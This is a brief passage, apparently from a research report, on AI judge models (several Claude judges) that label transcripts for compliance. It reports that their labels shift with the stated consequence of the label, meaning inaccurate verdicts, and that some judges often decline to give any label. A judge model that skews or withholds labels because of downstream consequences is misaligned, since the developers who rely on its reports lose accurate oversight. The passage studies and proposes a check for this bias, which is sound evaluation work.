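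A stricter definition of compliance reduced the errors to between 6.7% and 23.3% for most of the Claude judges, but several of these judges then often declined to give a label. An explicit option to decline also helped, but under the first condition some judges still gave the wrong label in up to 26.7% of cases. Developers can check for this bias with little effort by running the same transcripts with the stated consequence reversed, because an impartial judge would give the same labels both times.
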